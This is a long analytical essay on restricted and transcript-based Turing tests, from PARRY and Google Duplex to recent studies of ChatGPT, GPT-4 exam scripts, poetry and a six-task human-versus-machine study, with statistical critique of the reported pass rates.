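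The study is weak evidence about live conversation because a reader with 16 comments has more text than a reader with one, but still can't ask about a suspicious remark. In an interview, extra time is valuable mainly because the judge can ask follow-up questions.

### Two-hour interviews and a $20,000 bet

Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or more might be more demanding, and would better show whether a model could keep up a long-running fraud. The best-known plan for such a test dates from 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (2002) sets the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

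*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of a bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. In each trial, three judges each interview the computer and each of three people by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The judges don't know the people, and both the people and the computer may invent their life stories. A committee of three picks the judges and the human witnesses. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat on it or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third.

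The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four witnesses from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking stops the computer from passing just because the judges call everyone human. A test session consists of at least three trials, but the published rules do not specify how many the computer must pass, and that number greatly affects its chances. A machine with a 30 per cent chance of fooling each judge would meet the first condition in about 22 per cent of trials. It would have about a 52 per cent chance of meeting that condition in at least one of three trials, and about a 1 per cent chance of meeting it in all three. The committee can settle such details before a session.

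At the pace of the 15-minute games, a judge and a witness could exchange about 175 messages in two hours. That would give the judge time to check the witness's life story for contradictions, teach the witness a new game or return to a subject an hour later. The committee can also appoint experts on machines as judges, whereas Turing did not want experts on his 1952 jury.

Such long interviews yield a small sample. Three trials take 72 hours and produce only nine verdicts on the computer, while the 15-minute study produced 396 verdicts in 99 hours, one per game. Nine verdicts after long, hostile questioning could reveal that a machine stops being convincing in its second hour, but they would be much less useful for measuring how often it fools people.

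None of the trials held so far meets these conditions. After the Eugene Goostman announcement, *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that Kurzweil had not conceded and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed. The bet runs until the end of 2029, when the rules provide for a final session. Kurzweil, a committee member or the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can call one earlier, but Kurzweil or a committee member would have to find the money for it.

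Users of the prediction website Manifold can trade on the question *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* It resolves to yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, and to no if it announces that Kapor has, so a pass in another experiment would not count. In July 2025, four months after the first reports of GPT-4.5's 73 per cent pass rate, traders gave Kurzweil a 60 per cent chance of winning.

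## Tests confined to one field, role or community

In the first Loebner Prize, each witness discussed only one topic because the programs could not manage open conversation. Organisers can also restrict the role a witness plays or the group it claims to belong to. These restrictions narrow what the machine has to talk about, but they also change what the judge should expect from a human.

Suppose a program gives an irrelevant reply to 40 per cent of questions and an ordinary person to 2 per cent, so that such a reply is 20 times as likely to come from the program. If the human witness is instead a patient whose illness leads to irrelevant replies 30 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and the judge learns almost nothing from an irrelevant reply.

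Other restrictions make the machine's task harder. A program that can chat convincingly as a student may still fail to pass as a rock climber if the judges are climbers themselves.

### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby's group at Stanford University built PARRY, the program that imitated a paranoid patient, to model how paranoia works. PARRY scanned each message for hostile or friendly intentions. An insult raised its anger score, a threat raised its fear score, and either one also raised its mistrust score. The program then chose a reply from lists of prepared sentences based on the topic and the three scores. A strong version had delusions about the Mafia, while a weak version was only suspicious.

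Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, had eight psychiatrists interview the program PARRY and a hospitalised paranoid patient by teletype, without telling them that either might be a program. The psychiatrists rated how paranoid each seemed from 0 to 9, and 33 others did the same from transcripts. Leaving out ties, 15 of 35 judges rated PARRY as more paranoid, which is close enough to half to be explained by chance. In a third set of interviews, with patients who were not paranoid, almost all the ratings were zero, so the teletype did not make people seem paranoid.

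PARRY therefore seemed about as paranoid as a real patient, but nobody had yet asked whether it seemed human. For *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) sent pairs of transcripts to new judges, 100 psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer model, and asked which one it was. They included the computer scientists because critics might say that psychiatrists know patients but not programs. The last row of the table comes from a later experiment with a deliberately bad version of PARRY.

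| Judges who replied | Program | Right | Program's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 psychiatrists | PARRY | 21 | 49% |
| 67 computer scientists | PARRY | 32 | 52% |
| 69 psychiatrists | PARRY with random replies | 34 | 51% |

PARRY's win rate across the first two groups combined was 51 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from about 43 to 59 per cent. That result would pass even an equivalence test with a 10-point margin, which Llama 3.1 failed with student judges. The interval is somewhat too narrow, because the judges all read transcripts from the same eight pairs of interviews. Only a handful of patients took part, and one of them gave at least four interviews, so many judges were comparing PARRY with the same person.

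The bigger problem is that the interviewers did not know about the program. Colby and Hilf withheld this so that the interviewers would not ask questions designed to catch a machine, which Colby and Hilf considered irrelevant. The transcripts therefore contained ordinary psychiatric questions, the kind PARRY could handle best. An assistant also corrected the interviewers' spelling before their messages reached the program. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves.

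### How the illness excused the program

Colby and colleagues recorded what the interviewing psychiatrists said as they rated each reply. One psychiatrist asked PARRY whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, and it answered that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist recognised this as a non-sequitur, but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. The same psychiatrist interpreted another reply as "evasiveness about my evasiveness" and called it characteristic of paranoia. When PARRY answered "How do you mean?" with "Shouldn't I be?", the psychiatrist thought the question was at fault.

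These psychiatrists' comments show how easily they could attribute a bad reply to paranoia, but they had no reason to suspect a program, so the comments are not evidence that they would have missed one. Three clinicians who tried early versions of PARRY diagnosed brain damage instead of paranoia. Colby's group traced this to the program's poor understanding of English, which had made its replies look inattentive.

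The group had also noticed the opposite effect in informal trials. When human witnesses joked or played games instead of answering seriously, ordinary judges could not tell them from a program with a limited grasp of language. Judges rely on witnesses to follow the usual rules of conversation, so a role that lets witnesses break those rules removes much of the evidence.

Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, tested how far playing a paranoid patient could excuse a program's irrelevant replies. They changed PARRY so that it picked its prepared sentences at random, regardless of what the interviewer typed, and two psychiatrists interviewed it. Other psychiatrists then compared the transcripts with interviews of real patients, and 34 of the 69 who replied identified the program correctly. In a draft chapter, *Validation*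 (1974), Colby wrote that a poor model's passing "strongly suggests the test is weak".

The psychiatrists noticed how strange the random replies were. The same mailing asked them to rate features such as thought disorder, again from 0 to 9, and *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974) gives the averages as 2.99 for the patients and 5.94 for the random program. This was a strong clue, but the judges apparently did not treat disordered thinking as a sign of a machine, which was reasonable given the kind of patient they expected.

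Ordinary PARRY scored 3.78 for thought disorder, much closer to the patients' score. It differed significantly from the patients on seven of 12 such scales. For example, it seemed more bizarre, angry and suspicious than the patients and less able to understand the interviewer, but it seemed to have fewer delusions. Colby and Hilf preferred these ratings to asking which witness was the machine, because they could use the ratings to see what to improve.

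In replying to critics, Colby said that PARRY did reasonably well as a model of being paranoid and of being a patient, but failed as a model of being a person because it knew too little. He also said that when people communicate by teletype, "almost anything is accepted as being human". That describes his own test well but was too pessimistic as a general rule, since judges who could choose their questions freely later detected ELIZA about three times in four.

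### Google Duplex and the telephone booking

In May 2018, Google presented Duplex, a system that telephoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings in a human-sounding voice. John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, discussed it at Google's developer conference. Peng (2018), in *Alphabet Chairman*, quotes him as saying, "In the domain of making appointments, it passes the Turing test". Hennessy called this an extraordinary breakthrough but said that Duplex did not pass the test in general terms.

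Hennessy gave no pass rate, and nobody appears to have published one. For *The conversational action test*, Albert, Housley and colleagues (2025) collected every public recording of Duplex they could find. They found five complete calls and some fragments, which seemed to have been edited before release. Unlike Turing's judges, the staff who answered the calls were taking a booking and had no particular reason to wonder whether the caller was human, so their position was closer to that of the people who confided in ELIZA.

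The restriction to bookings also protected Duplex from questions it could not answer. At a demonstration the following month, a reporter playing the restaurant's part asked whether the diners had any allergies or needed a high chair. According to Fortune (2018), Duplex passed the call to a human operator. Google said this was part of the design and that the system completed most of its tasks alone and could recognise those it couldn't. The New York Times later reported that call-centre workers handled up to a quarter of the calls.

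A pass rate for Duplex would need a rule for counting calls that a person took over. If the system begins 100 calls, hands over 20 and sounds human in the other 80, its pass rate is 100 per cent of the calls it finished but 80 per cent of those it began. A test would also need human callers with similar requests as a baseline, and the staff answering would need to know that some callers were machines.

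Albert and colleagues doubt that such a trial would be worthwhile, because passing as human in so narrow a call is "hardly the central challenge". People who answer the telephone assume that the caller is a person, so the caller only has to avoid giving them a reason to doubt it. Google still benefited from that assumption. Once Duplex began its calls by announcing that it was an automated service, businesses apparently started to ignore the calls, and Google eventually withdrew the service.

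Albert and colleagues compare how Duplex and human callers handle each step of a call, rather than asking people to spot the machine. They pay particular attention to repair, which means noticing and fixing misunderstandings. A booking script can cover the usual questions, but it is harder to prepare for every possible misunderstanding. Albert and colleagues credit the sociologist Harry Collins with the idea that a well-designed test should focus on repair.

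### A contest without conversation

The 2K BotPrize, first held in 2008, was a Turing test for video games, an idea that Philip Hingston of Edith Cowan University in Australia had proposed. Judges played the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004 against people and bots (programs that control a character), with the chat function turned off, and rated how human each opponent seemed.

In the first contest, no bot outscored any human player. In 2012, two bots beat the human players' average score. A team from the University of Texas at Austin had based one of them partly on observations of how people play. The other, by Romanian doctoral student Mihai Polceanu, imitated its opponents' reactions, much as ELIZA repeated users' words back to them.

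The human players' average rating for humanness that year was only 41.4 per cent, so the bots had a low baseline to beat. The players were trying to win and had no reason to spend time convincing anyone that they were human, and efficient play may well look mechanical. The judges could not ask questions or add new obstacles to test an opponent's reactions, so they had to judge by movement and shooting alone. A bot that passes under these rules has imitated a person's style of play but has not been tested on anything else.

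### People who pass as members of a group

Collins and another sociologist, Robert Evans, turned the imitation game back into a contest between people. In their version, the judge and one witness belong to a group, such as a profession or a religion, and the other witness pretends to. The pretender's success shows how well outsiders understand the group.

Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise that usually go together. Contributory expertise is the ability to do something, such as build a detector or climb a cliff. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about it the way practitioners do. Someone can acquire interactional expertise without ever doing the activity, but it usually takes long immersion in conversation with practitioners, because much of what they know is not in any textbook.

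Collins tested himself in an experiment published in 2006. He had spent decades studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves but had never done their research. He and a physicist from the field answered the same technical questions, and nine other physicists in the field compared the answers. Seven could not decide which answers were the physicist's, and two wrongly chose Collins's.

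No judge was correct, two were incorrect and seven were undecided, so the identification ratio is (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or −0.22. Two definite verdicts are far too few to show that Collins was more convincing than the physicist. The seven undecided judges are better evidence for his claim, since specialists might have been expected to spot a sociologist. But they judged written answers and could not ask follow-up questions.

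In related experiments, colour-blind people could pass as people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch were poor at pretending to have it. This fits the theory, because colour-blind people grow up among others who constantly talk about colour, while few people spend much time listening to conversations about perfect pitch.

The distinction matters for a machine that learns from text because a written test directly measures only interactional expertise. A model could discuss laboratory technique well enough to fool a chemist without being able to perform it, just as Collins could discuss gravitational-wave detectors. Segersven and Henttonen argue that such conversation is still a real accomplishment, and that critics who call it surface mimicry underestimate how much knowledge it takes to sustain.

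They also point out that the judges need expertise. Judges catch an impostor when they are better at telling members from outsiders than the impostor is at talking like a member. Members of a group who have little contact with one another may share no knowledge that would expose an impostor. A pass before such judges would reflect the group's lack of shared knowledge more than the machine's ability.

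### Rock climbers

In 2025, Segersven and his colleague Ilkka Arminen tested a language model among rock climbers. Segersven and Henttonen report that the model knew the facts and used climbing slang fluently, but could not talk convincingly about bodily experiences such as fear or about the discipline of training.

This result does not settle whether a machine needs a body to talk about fear on a cliff as climbers do. According to the theory of interactional expertise, someone who has listened to enough climbers should be able to do so without having felt that fear, just as Collins could discuss gravitational-wave physics without having run a detector. The model's training data may have lacked the right conversations, or the prompt may not have drawn on them.

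The climbers' success also seems to conflict with the San Diego study, in which questions about human experiences were among the least useful. The climbers may have asked a different kind of question. A climber who asks about fear on a particular type of route knows what other climbers say about it, and can recognise an answer that is merely plausible.

### The Finnish test

The Finnish trial of ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026 applied this sociological method to a whole country. Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail, partly because even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority in an earlier imitation game.

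Participants came from a database at Tampere University, and 36 of the 66 who registered completed a game. The software arranged them in a ring, so each person judged the next person's answers. Judges gave and explained a verdict after every question, and another on the whole conversation at the end.

ChatGPT wrote its own persona prompt, which described a Finnish student or employee aged 18 to 35 who chats casually. Its stated aim was to seem like a credible ordinary person rather than an intelligent or helpful one. The character was supposed to use incomplete sentences, small hesitations and everyday expressions, and could forget details or dodge a question. It was also supposed to avoid lists, textbook structure and constant friendly approval.

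The nearly even split in the final verdicts gives an identification ratio of (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or 0.03. The 95 per cent interval follows from the published standard deviation of 0.97:

*0.03 ± 2.03 × 0.97 ÷ √36 = 0.03 ± 0.33*

The interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. On the same scale, ELIZA's 23 per cent win rate in San Diego is a ratio of 0.54 and GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is −0.46, both outside the interval. The Finnish test was therefore large enough to show that ChatGPT 5.2 did better than ELIZA did in San Diego and worse than GPT-4.5 with its persona.

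The Finnish test was too small to distinguish a pass from a narrower failure. Llama 3.1 had a ratio of −0.12 with its persona and 0.24 without it, and both fall within the Finnish interval. Jones and Bergen counted the first as a pass, but the second was clearly a failure among the students. The Finnish test also had no English-language group playing under the same rules, so it can't show whether Finnish made the model easier to detect, though it makes a very large handicap unlikely.

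The individual rounds provide more data. Of 178 verdicts after a single question, 66 were right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. Averaged over the 36 judges, the ratio was −0.03, with an interval from about −0.21 to 0.15. This interval is narrower partly because judges were undecided in almost a quarter of the rounds, which pulls the ratio towards zero. Judges could do better with several answers to compare, though there is no sign of this in the final verdicts.

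### Misled by spoken Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 rounds by what the judge had mainly relied on:

| Basis of the judgement | Rounds | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language and style | 58 | −0.35 |
| Personal experiences, feelings or tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Supposed strengths and limits of AI | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings or sensations | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

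Judges who relied on language did worse than chance. Their most common error was to take everyday spoken Finnish as a sign of a human. Sixteen judges explicitly did this, in 23 rounds, and were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six.

Segersven and Henttonen use one exchange to illustrate how style misled the judges. A judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer, in casual Finnish, suggested worrying less about other people's opinions. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the casual answer because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, and ignored how much more specific the other one was.

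In earlier games between people, language had been the most reliable way to expose a pretender, because outsiders rarely master a group's way of speaking. Judges who relied on language failed to expose a model that had generated its own instruction to use everyday expressions, because its weaknesses differed from those of a human outsider.

This mistake does not fully explain the result, however. Without the 23 rounds in which the verdict depended on spoken Finnish, the judges would have been right 64 times, wrong 55 times and undecided 36 times, a ratio of only 0.06. Leaving out every round in which the verdict depended on language raises the ratio to about 0.14. That is equivalent to being right in about 57 per cent of rounds if judges always reached a definite verdict, so ChatGPT's answers must have been fairly convincing in other respects too.

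The comparison between strategies is also tentative, because the two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39 per cent of the rounds and the judges chose their own questions. Judges who had relied on personal experiences at least once were less confident in their final verdicts, even though that approach was right more often than it was wrong. Their lower confidence may explain why the better approach did not spread.

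### Imitating one person

In the narrowest tests, a system imitates one particular person. In the November 2026 study by Wellyanto and colleagues, a system built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had to convince people who knew one of the study's authors that it was him. It won seven of 20 rounds against him.

Wellyanto and colleagues had first measured how well people do at the same task. They recruited ten groups of three people who knew each other well, and each person took a turn as judge, impostor and real target. The judges identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57 per cent (interval 39 to 73 per cent). That result is compatible with guessing, even though the judges talked for ten minutes in nearly every round.

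The human impostors won 43 per cent of their rounds, and the machine won 35 per cent of its rounds against the author, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 36 points in the impostors' favour to 19 points in the machine's. The impostors and the machine also imitated different people, and the author may be unusually easy or difficult to copy. In the rounds against the machine, the author was typing in two chats at once, which may have made him write less like himself.

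The judges did not know that a machine might be taking part. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player could have been an AI, six of the 20 said they had suspected it. The other 14 had been looking for a human impostor, much as PARRY's interviewers had been looking for signs of illness. A judge with that expectation may mistake a repetitive message for a poor impression, although the same message would have exposed the machine in an ordinary Turing test.

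Many participants found the machine's impression exaggerated. It used too many emojis and repeated the author's favourite phrases in the same format. One judge called it incompetent and became suspicious when it did not respond to the insult, since the real author would have objected. Another correctly chose the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had attended a bachelor party. The machine had access to the same conversation but did not take up the subject.

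Such clues are useful only to someone who knows the person. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a similar project, the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances of a volunteer ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Current methods failed to convince the acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

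## Tests on single pieces of work

Many reported passes come from transcript tests that involve no conversation. The judge reads a poem, exam script, caption or sometimes a single word, and says whether a person or a machine wrote it.

The result depends on the score guessing would give, whether the judges knew a machine might be involved, and whether somebody picked the best of the machine's attempts beforehand.

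### Judges who knew and judges who didn't

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, had 830 Americans read replies to 18 short descriptions of couples' problems. For each problem, the judges saw either a therapist's reply or one from ChatGPT, chosen at random, and said whether it was written by a human therapist or by "ChatGPT pretending to be a therapist". They therefore knew that a reply might be an imitation, and guessing would have been right half the time.

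The judges correctly identified 56.1 per cent of the therapists' replies and 51.2 per cent of ChatGPT's, which gives an imitation detectability of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. They attributed 49 per cent of ChatGPT's replies to a therapist, seven percentage points less than for the therapists' own replies.

Hatch and colleagues had predicted that the two accuracy rates would be almost equal, and they treated the five-point difference between them as evidence that judges could not tell the replies apart. But that difference measures the judges' bias towards one answer rather than their ability to tell the replies apart. Judges who recognised 90 per cent of each kind would show no difference. The better evidence is that both rates are close to 50 per cent.

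All 830 judges read the same 36 replies, two for each problem, so the figures are less precise than the number of judges suggests. Detectability ranged from 0.41 for one problem to 0.69 for another. If the 18 problems are treated as a sample of all those that Hatch and colleagues could have used, the 95 per cent interval runs from just under 0.50 to about 0.58. Narrowing it would take more replies, since adding judges would have little effect.

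*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which the judges were exam markers who did not know they were taking part. In summer 2023, the researchers set up accounts for 33 fictitious psychology students at the University of Reading and used them to submit 63 scripts written by GPT-4 to unsupervised online exams. Real students submitted 1,134 scripts to the same exams. The markers flagged four of the 63 GPT-4 scripts for suspected misconduct of any kind and mentioned AI in only two cases, so 94 per cent went undetected.

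That 94 per cent is not comparable with the pass rates in other trials, because nobody asked the markers who had written each script. There is also no fixed score for guessing, because markers could flag as many or as few scripts as they liked. A fairer measure would compare the 6 per cent of AI scripts that markers flagged with the share of real students' scripts they flagged. That human baseline would still be doubtful, because Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some of the real students had also used AI.

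ChatGPT was in the news every day, and the markers' department had told them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true or cited sources that didn't support the claim. But a marker who flags a script may be accusing an honest student, while a judge in an experiment can answer "machine" without consequence. The trial is good evidence that a student who cheated this way in 2023 would probably have gone undetected, but it doesn't measure how well the same markers would have done if someone had asked them to find GPT-4's scripts.

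### Chosen and tidied outputs

Scarfe and colleagues discarded none of GPT-4's answers and changed little beyond removing reference lists and formatting the essays. Their result therefore applies to GPT-4 used with a one-sentence prompt and close to the least possible effort.

Thirteen experts, most of them psychologists, wrote the human therapy replies in two groups. Each group answered half of the problems, then voted for the other group's best replies. The research team chose ChatGPT's replies from several attempts in a similar way. This treated both sides alike, but the judges saw ChatGPT's replies only after people, most of whom knew couple therapy, had picked them.

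A poor imitator can look good if someone selects its best work. Suppose a machine writes a convincing reply one time in five. If it makes five attempts, at least one will be convincing about 67 per cent of the time, and someone who can recognise a convincing reply can pick it.

Researchers sometimes edit the human-written text as well. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, a 2025 study, raters compared seven decisions by a person with seven by an AI, each with a written reason. Beforehand, the researchers removed statements that gave away who had made the decision, dropped human statements of fewer than three words and corrected people's typing and grammatical errors. These edits make sense if the aim is to compare the reasoning, but typos and very short messages are two of the more common signs of a human writer, so the result may not hold for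 unedited text.

### Mistaken for human, preferred or correct

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, report separate experiments on recognition and preference. In the first, people with no expertise in poetry read poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, and tried to tell them apart. They were right in 46.6 per cent of 16,340 judgements, while guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. According to Nature Asia, the poems they most often judged to be AI-generated were all by human poets.

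With so many judgements, 46.6 per cent is too far below 50 to be due to chance. The readers must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of poem and misread it, so "indistinguishable" isn't quite accurate.

In the second experiment, 696 other readers rated poems for qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told one group that people had written the poems, told another that AI had, and told the third nothing. Readers who believed the poems were by AI gave them lower ratings, whoever had written them. The group told nothing preferred ChatGPT's poems.

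Porter and Machery suggest that readers preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook them for human work because they expected to like human poems more. This explanation doesn't show whether the poems are good. In his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that they are not.

Hatch and colleagues' judges also rated each reply on qualities such as empathy and suitability for therapy, before guessing who had written it. On a scale from 5 to 35, ChatGPT averaged 27.7 and the therapists 26.1. The gap was much larger between the replies judges attributed to therapists, which averaged 29.5, and those they attributed to ChatGPT, which averaged 23.8. Hatch and colleagues see this as a possible sign of "technophobia", but the judges may have attributed the replies they disliked to ChatGPT. The poem experiment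 avoids this problem because Porter and Machery assigned the labels themselves.

In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* (2025), participants mistook half of the AI's weight-loss advice for human advice but still found the human advice slightly more helpful. In *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox* (2024), 32 people each judged 16 excerpts, half of them by Jukebox, an OpenAI music generator from 2020. They judged Jukebox's music to be human-made 30 per cent of the time, and human music 61 per cent of the time. Faults in the older system's recordings may have helped listeners identify them.

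| Work | Average share identified correctly (chance is 50%) | Which did people rate higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy replies | 54% | The machine's |
| Poems | 47% | The machine's |
| Weight-loss advice | 56% | The human's, slightly |
| Music | 66% | The human's |

In *A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind publication, participants read arguments for moral and other choices and tried to tell whether a person or a language model had written them. Their accuracy was above chance but below 75 per cent. They had no overall preference for the human arguments and favoured the machine's in particularly difficult moral cases. They also tended to disagree with arguments that weighed costs against benefits, possibly because they expected a machine to reason that way.

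None of these ratings measures whether the work is correct. A warm, well-written reply can still be bad advice for the couple. The exam grades come closest to doing so, because the markers assessed the answers against a marking scheme.

GPT-4's scripts scored about five percentage points higher than the students' on average, or half the gap between degree classes. Their median was higher in four of the five modules. The exception was the final-year module, which had only three GPT-4 scripts. These figures exclude the four scripts that markers flagged, but including them would hardly have changed the result.

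Scarfe and colleagues also report an 83.4 per cent chance that the AI scripts would outperform real ones. To calculate this, they repeatedly drew as many student scripts from a module as there were AI scripts and compared the two medians. The figure therefore compares groups of scripts and isn't the chance that one AI script beats one student's. The GPT-4 scripts had the higher median in nearly every draw in four modules and in 19 per cent of draws in the fifth, and the average of the five is about 83 per cent.

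### Six tasks in one study

The largest study of this kind is *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges.

In the three language tasks, people and machines wrote captions for photographs, named a word they associated with another word, and held conversations. In two of the three vision tasks, they picked the dominant colour of an image and listed three things in it. For the third, the researchers recorded where people looked in an image and had machines predict a similar path. In each test, a human judge saw one answer or conversation and decided whether it came from a person or a machine. About half of the answers came from machines.

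The table gives the results for human judges and for classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on answers from known sources.

| Task | Machine judged human | Person judged human | Detectability, human judges | Detectability, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 54% | 67% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Word association | 53% | 58% | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Conversation | 53% | 66% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Dominant colour | 39% | 55% | 0.58 | Lower than people's |
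| Objects in an image | 37% | 53% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Eye movements | 50% | 63% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that machines are close to passing, and detectability is near 0.5 in every row. But in every task, judges called people's answers human more often than they did machines' answers, by five to 16 percentage points. The gap for conversations is 13 points, the same as for GPT-4 in the live two-party trial of 2024.

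These are averages over machines of very different quality. Judges mistook captions by BLIP, the best imitator, for human ones 63 per cent of the time, and captions by ClipCap 40 per cent of the time. Many of the systems were also old by the time of publication. An early version of the study dates from November 2022 and has the same title, *Human or Machine?*, as the later speech trial. Zhang and colleagues also gave all six tasks to GPT-4o, whose detectability ranged from 0.44 for objects to 0.56 for eye movements.

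Some of the tasks give judges little basis for telling machines from people. In the colour task, people and machines chose from a list of 11 colours. If a machine picks the same colour as a person for 80 per cent of images, no judge can do better than chance on those images. Even a judge who was always right about the other 20 per cent would score only 0.6 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1). A score near 0.5 may therefore show only that people and machines often gave the same answer.

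A different weakness of the eye-movement task is that a machine could do well by producing a natural-looking path, even if the path had little to do with the image. When the researchers superimposed a person's eye movements from one image on another, judges were right only half the time, which suggests they could not tell whether someone was looking at sensible parts of the image. They were right 82 per cent of the time when the supposed eye never moved.

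### Reading a conversation or asking the questions

In the conversation task, pairs of people, pairs of machines and mixed pairs exchanged up to 24 messages on a set topic such as music or sport. Judges then read all or part of the exchange and called the speakers human 64 per cent of the time when both were people and 57 per cent when both were machines. Antipov reports that this difference was not statistically significant.

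The gap was wider in mixed conversations, where judges took the person for human 68 per cent of the time and the machine 44 per cent. Seeing the two side by side probably helped judges tell them apart. BlenderBot, a chatbot made by Meta, seemed human 67 per cent of the time when it talked to itself but only 49 per cent when it talked to a person.

When GPT-3 talked to itself, it sometimes repeated sentences or ended the conversation early. Zhang and colleagues replaced those conversations with new ones, and shortened long replies from newer models to match the length of people's messages. They explain that such faults could make the test trivially easy. Removing them is reasonable for studying subtler clues, but it makes the machines seem more human than they would to someone using them.

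Zhang and colleagues also ran a live three-party test with a mobile app. A judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and identified both correctly in all ten conversations.

This 100 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because only seven of the ten conversations tested whether GPT-3.5 could pass as human. In the other three, the person was pretending to be a machine and the model had instructions to show that it was one. Seven correct answers out of seven would be unlikely if the judges were guessing (1 chance in 128), but they are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 59 per cent.

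The judges managed this in an average of only 2.5 exchanges. One judge asked the witnesses to name an AI project they had worked on. The model replied in a complete sentence that it hadn't worked on one but knew how AI could help to analyse neural data, while the human witness typed "Object recognition". Zhang and colleagues mention other clues, including refusals to discuss certain subjects and differences in the length and speed of replies.

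A later repeat of the live test used Llama 3 without the safeguards that might make it admit to being an AI. Twenty-eight people took part in 188 tests. The judges made mistakes but did better in longer conversations, which lasted up to eight exchanges.

The change from a perfect score to an imperfect one doesn't prove that Llama was harder to catch. Judges who identified GPT-3.5 correctly 90 per cent of the time would still have only a 48 per cent chance of getting all seven right. The second experiment also used a different model and different people, so it can't isolate the effect of the safeguards.

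The judges' freedom to ask questions also cannot explain the perfect score. The conversations that others read were between people chatting about a set topic, who had not been asked to expose a machine. In the comparison by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, questioners were only four points more accurate than readers.

### Classifiers, experts and captioning scores

The classifiers in the six-task study were support vector machines, simple programs that look for a boundary between human and machine answers after each answer has been turned into a list of numbers. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* concludes that machines are "far better than we are at spotting each other". It highlights the word-association result, in which the classifier recognised 91 per cent of the machines' words and people recognised 47 per cent.

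The word-association figure overstates the classifier's ability. Some models chose a word because it lay close to the cue on their own numerical map of the language, so a classifier that used the same map could recognise their words almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues pooled results from three maps to reduce this advantage, but pooling doesn't remove it.

To make the comparison with untrained people fairer, Zhang and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on only as many examples as people saw in an experiment with feedback (for instance, 16 conversations or 40 captions). People then did better than the classifiers with captions and colours, and about as well with conversations. The classifiers stayed ahead in the other three tasks.

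The classifiers were still better than people at judging captions and word associations when tested on machines that were not in their training data. They were slightly worse at judging conversations, but they saw only single sentences, while people could read the whole exchange. BlenderBot was the hardest machine for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier.

Human judges with relevant knowledge did somewhat better than others. Zhang and colleagues gave the tests to 33 AI experts, who recognised more of the mach­ine answers than non-experts did but were no better at recognising human ones. Feedback helped ordinary judges slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

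In the caption task, there was little connection between how often judges took a system for human and how well it scored on a standard benchmark. Developers usually assess captions with measures such as BLEU, which counts how many words and phrases a caption shares with captions that people wrote for the same image. A system called GIT had a higher captioning score than BLIP, yet judges took BLIP for human more often.

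Zhang and colleagues explain the difference between imitating people and being accurate with a photograph of a partly hidden dog. If people and the machine all mistake it for a wolf, the machine is wrong but has imitated people well. A machine can also describe an image accurately but miss what a person would find striking about it.

The evidence for a weak link is limited because the comparison covered only nine captioning systems. Even if the measured correlation were zero, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.66 to 0.66, which is compatible with a fairly strong link in either direction. In the object task, accuracy and imitation did go together. Detectron, a Meta system with outstanding scores on the usual accuracy measures, was also the best imitator and was taken for human 49 per cent of the time.

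## Whether passing is evidence of general capability

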